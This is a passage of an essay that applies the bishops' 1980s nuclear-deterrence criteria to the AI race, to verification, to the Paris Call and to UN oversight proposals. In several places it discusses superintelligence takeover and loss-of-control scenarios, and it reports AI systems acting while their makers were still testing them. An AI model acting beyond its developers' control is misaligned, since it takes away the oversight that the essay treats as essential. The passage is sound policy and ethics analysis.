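An AI catastrophe might also leave most of creation intact. If a misused or uncontrolled system released a disease that killed only people, fish and forests would do well. The Methodist bishops' list of what nuclear war endangers, which begins with air and water, would have little bearing on such an event. The Catholic bishops' order, which puts the human person first, would fit it better. In the future that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, however, a superintelligence uses the planet's matter and energy for its own ends and hardly anything survives, which would be worse for the created order than any nuclear war.

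Another argument from creation theology fits loss of control over AI better, though no church seems to have developed it. In Genesis, God gives human beings dominion. On the stewardship reading, they hold it in trust, and a trustee may not pass the trust to someone else without the owner's consent. If people built a system they could not control and it came to run the world, they would have given away dominion that was not theirs to give. This would wrong God even if nobody died and the system looked after the forests well. The argument also avoids Hauerwas's complaint that the Methodist bishops treated survival as the highest good.

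It is hard to say how much delegation to machines is too much. People already let machines fly aircraft and trade shares, and few people think this surrenders dominion. A church would need a test, such as whether people can still take the task back.

### Hearings, drafts and graded authority

The Catholic bishops' method needs the least adjustment to apply to AI. They asked the Reagan administration whether it aimed its weapons at civilians and got a written answer. Bishops could likewise ask AI companies what test result would make them stop, who would decide, and whether anyone outside the company could check. They could also draw on the United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN says exists to give governments rigorous, independent assessments. The Pontifical Academy's scientists did roughly the same for John Paul II.

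Grading the authority of each statement suits AI even better than it suited missiles, because the facts about AI change faster. The bishops spent two and a half years on their letter and reviewed it five years later. A letter on AI that took as long would describe obsolete systems by the time it appeared. If it separated principles from applications, its writers could revise the applications every year without seeming to change the principles.

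Publishing drafts lets critics correct mistakes, but it also invites lobbying. The White House got some of the changes it wanted in the third draft of the US bishops' 1983 pastoral letter, and AI companies would certainly try to do the same. The letter's effect on Catholic opinion seems to have faded within about two years, so one long document on AI is probably not enough to change opinion lastingly.

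### Three criteria for an AI company

Some AI companies defend their work by pointing to their rivals. Anthropic, for example, has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. The general argument is this:

1. Someone will build very advanced AI whether or not this company does.
2. Some of the others would build it carelessly.
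3. A careful company can improve safety research, industry habits and the law, but only if it is among the leaders.
4. The company is therefore right to build something that it admits is dangerous.

This argument resembles the case for deterrence, which also excuses a dangerous activity on the grounds of what others would do. But an American missile gives a Soviet general a reason not to fire, whereas one company's advanced AI model gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Because of this large difference, the bishops' three criteria for accepting deterrence all need some rewriting for AI.

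The bishops accepted a deterrent only if its sole purpose was to stop others from using nuclear weapons. A commercial company could not pass this test as written, because it also exists to make money. A fairer version would apply only to the dangerous part of an AI company's work, which is making systems more capable than any that exist. The company would have to justify that part by the protection it gives against careless rivals, not by sales.

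By the 1983 standard, a government failed if it planned to "prevail" in a nuclear war. An AI company would likewise fail if it spoke and planned as though the aim were to win the race. It would also fail if it lobbied against a rule that bound all its rivals equally, because that rule would remove its only stated reason for racing. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another careful project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. A company that makes such a promise and keeps it shows that it means what it says about rivals.

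The bishops held that having enough weapons to deter an attack is sufficient and that nobody should seek superiority. This standard worked for missiles because a country that can already destroy its attacker gains little deterrence from another thousand warheads. Being "at the frontier" of AI has no similar limit because it is a position relative to others, so each rival's advance raises the amount that counts as enough.

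The criterion has to become a rule that a company may match the most capable system in the world but may not be the first to exceed it. If every company obeyed, the race would stop, which counts in the rule's favor. Anthropic came close to this rule in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), where it said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. By this standard, any company that releases the strongest model in the world needs to justify doing so. It might answer that it must lead in order to be heard, but the Pentagon could have made the same argument for nuclear superiority.

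The bishops wanted people to judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. For AI, the equivalent of disarmament is a verified agreement to stop or slow the most dangerous work until someone can show that it is safe. The bishops' criterion then carries over almost unchanged, and each new model would have to make such an agreement more likely.

A company cannot sign treaties, so it has to be judged by whether it supports binding rules, opens itself to inspection and says in advance what terms it would accept. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. The first group has met this standard at least in words, but it would fail if, after a fixed period, it had only called for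 a slowdown while building faster.

The bishops set no deadline for their toleration of deterrence and named no one to judge whether their criteria were being met. More than thirty years passed before a pope said that the time for toleration was over. Anyone applying the criteria to AI should therefore set a fixed period, measured in months, and name the judge at the start. The bishops did insist on "continual public scrutiny" of what their government proposed to do with its deterrent (paragraph 187). Such scrutiny is hard to arrange for a company that keeps its best systems secret.

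A company that passed all three tests would be tolerated for a time. The bishops' critics warned in 1983 that governments would quote the acceptance and ignore its conditions, and a company's publicity department could easily do the same.

The bishops also warned the people who develop weapons. In paragraph 320 they recalled scientists who felt deep remorse for weapons they had helped to make, sometimes from the best motives. Some had believed that their weapons would make all others obsolete and convince the world that war was unthinkable. "Such efforts have ever proved illusory," the bishops wrote. This is in tension with their own acceptance of deterrence, which depends on weapons making war less thinkable. Still, the passage should trouble an engineer who joins a dangerous project to make it safer. But the bishops did not tell such people to leave, just as they did not tell workers in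 the arms industry to leave.

### Verification and an international authority

The bishops asked in paragraph 191 for a verifiable halt in new weapons, but nobody has yet negotiated an equivalent for AI. The closest thing to an agreed text is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces in full.

The signatory governments and companies promised to develop a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, publish the non-sensitive results and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". They made a weaker promise on outside evaluation, which they agreed to support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Nobody gained the power to inspect a company or stop a project.

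Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the declaration, including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. By either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and the signatories set no common limit on the risk a developer may take. A comparable arms control statement in 1983 would have been one signed by Norway, Canada and a few missile manufacturers, but not by the United States or the Soviet Union.

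The global authority the bishops wanted, with powers of inspection and enforcement, was far more ambitious. They added in paragraph 334 that it must not threaten any nation's sovereignty. It is hard to see how any body could enforce its commands on a nation without reducing that nation's sovereignty, and proposals for AI now have the same contradiction.

The September statement comes closest to this demand. Its signers asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. They did not mention enforcement. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed such calls from world leaders but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

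Guterres added a deadline on 23 November, when he urged member states at an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The bishops expected the authority they called for to take decades, and 43 years later it does not exist. A framework is much less ambitious, but a year is still very little time to develop one.

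The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. In this comparison AI is a technology to license. Leo XIV made a similar comparison when he wanted AI, like nuclear energy, to serve everyone. Licensing can work country by country if each country mostly bears the harm from its own accidents, but if a single AI system anywhere could endanger everyone, the countries that refuse to take part matter most.

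The United States is the obvious obstacle to an international agreement on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, told Zeff and colleagues that he hears Trump saying the only thing that matters is beating China. A major power also rejected international control at the start of the nuclear age. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. The bishops counted the plan as the first of several efforts whose results had been "far too limited".

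Verification is also harder for AI. Satellite images can show missile silos, and instruments can detect a nuclear test from thousands of miles away. Inspectors could count advanced chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but from outside they could not easily tell whether it was training a dangerous model or serving customers. Most of the promises in the Paris Call concern evaluation, which can help determine whether a known model is dangerous but cannot reveal a model that someone is building in secret.

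In paragraph 205, the bishops recommended independent initiatives, limited steps that one side takes without a treaty, for a set period, in the hope that the other will respond. If the other side does nothing, the first is no longer bound. The bishops cited President Kennedy's announcement in 1963 that the United States would give up further nuclear testing. The Soviet leader proposed a limited ban the next month, and a treaty followed.

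An AI company could try this by pausing its most advanced training for three months and inviting others to do the same. In September, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Kennedy's pause in testing was also isolated at first, but it worked partly because the Soviet Union could see for itself whether the tests had stopped. A company that wanted a similar result would have to let its rivals' inspectors in.

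### Counterparts to the verdicts of the 1980s

The Methodist bishops ruled out any use of nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone wants to rule out all use of AI. Many people do want to forbid particular uses. More than 200 prominent figures signed a call in September 2025 for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that AI must never cross. The popes have asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. In his speech to the Security Council, Guterres repeated his request for a binding treaty on them and called the integration of AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The American bishops raised a related worry in 1983, writing that command systems must not become "mere hair triggers for automatic launch on warning" (paragraph 189).

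These prohibitions are sensible, but they do little about loss of control. A ban on use may come too late because an AI system, unlike a warhead, can act before anyone decides to use it. In the cases cited in September, AI systems acted while their makers were still testing them.

The Methodists also refused to bless deterrence, even as they allowed governments to keep their warheads for a limited time. A church could take the same attitude to the race between AI companies, rejecting "our rivals will do it" as a justification without condemning everyone who works in the industry. Guterres's warning in September against a race to the bottom on AI safety points in this direction, as does Leo XIV's preference for building more slowly, but no church has stated this position as a formal judgment. It would have the same weakness as the Methodist position of 1986, because a company that a church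 neither blesses nor forbids can carry on as before.

The World Council's condemnation of producing nuclear weapons has the most active defenders when applied to AI. Benanti and the other signers of the 2025 call want to prohibit superintelligence for now, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban it by treaty. More than 60 civil society organizations and experts have asked for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI (Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

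A ban on production makes more sense for superintelligence than it did for warheads. The Vancouver delegates never explained why a weapon that stays in its bunker is already a crime, but if the danger of an AI system is that nobody can control it once it exists, then building it is the dangerous act. And as long as no one has built superintelligence, no one would have to disarm first. However, a ban would delay whatever good such a system might do, which was never a consideration with warheads. It would also be harder to define, because nobody has yet said exactly how capable a model must be for the ban to apply, whereas everyone can recognize a warhead.
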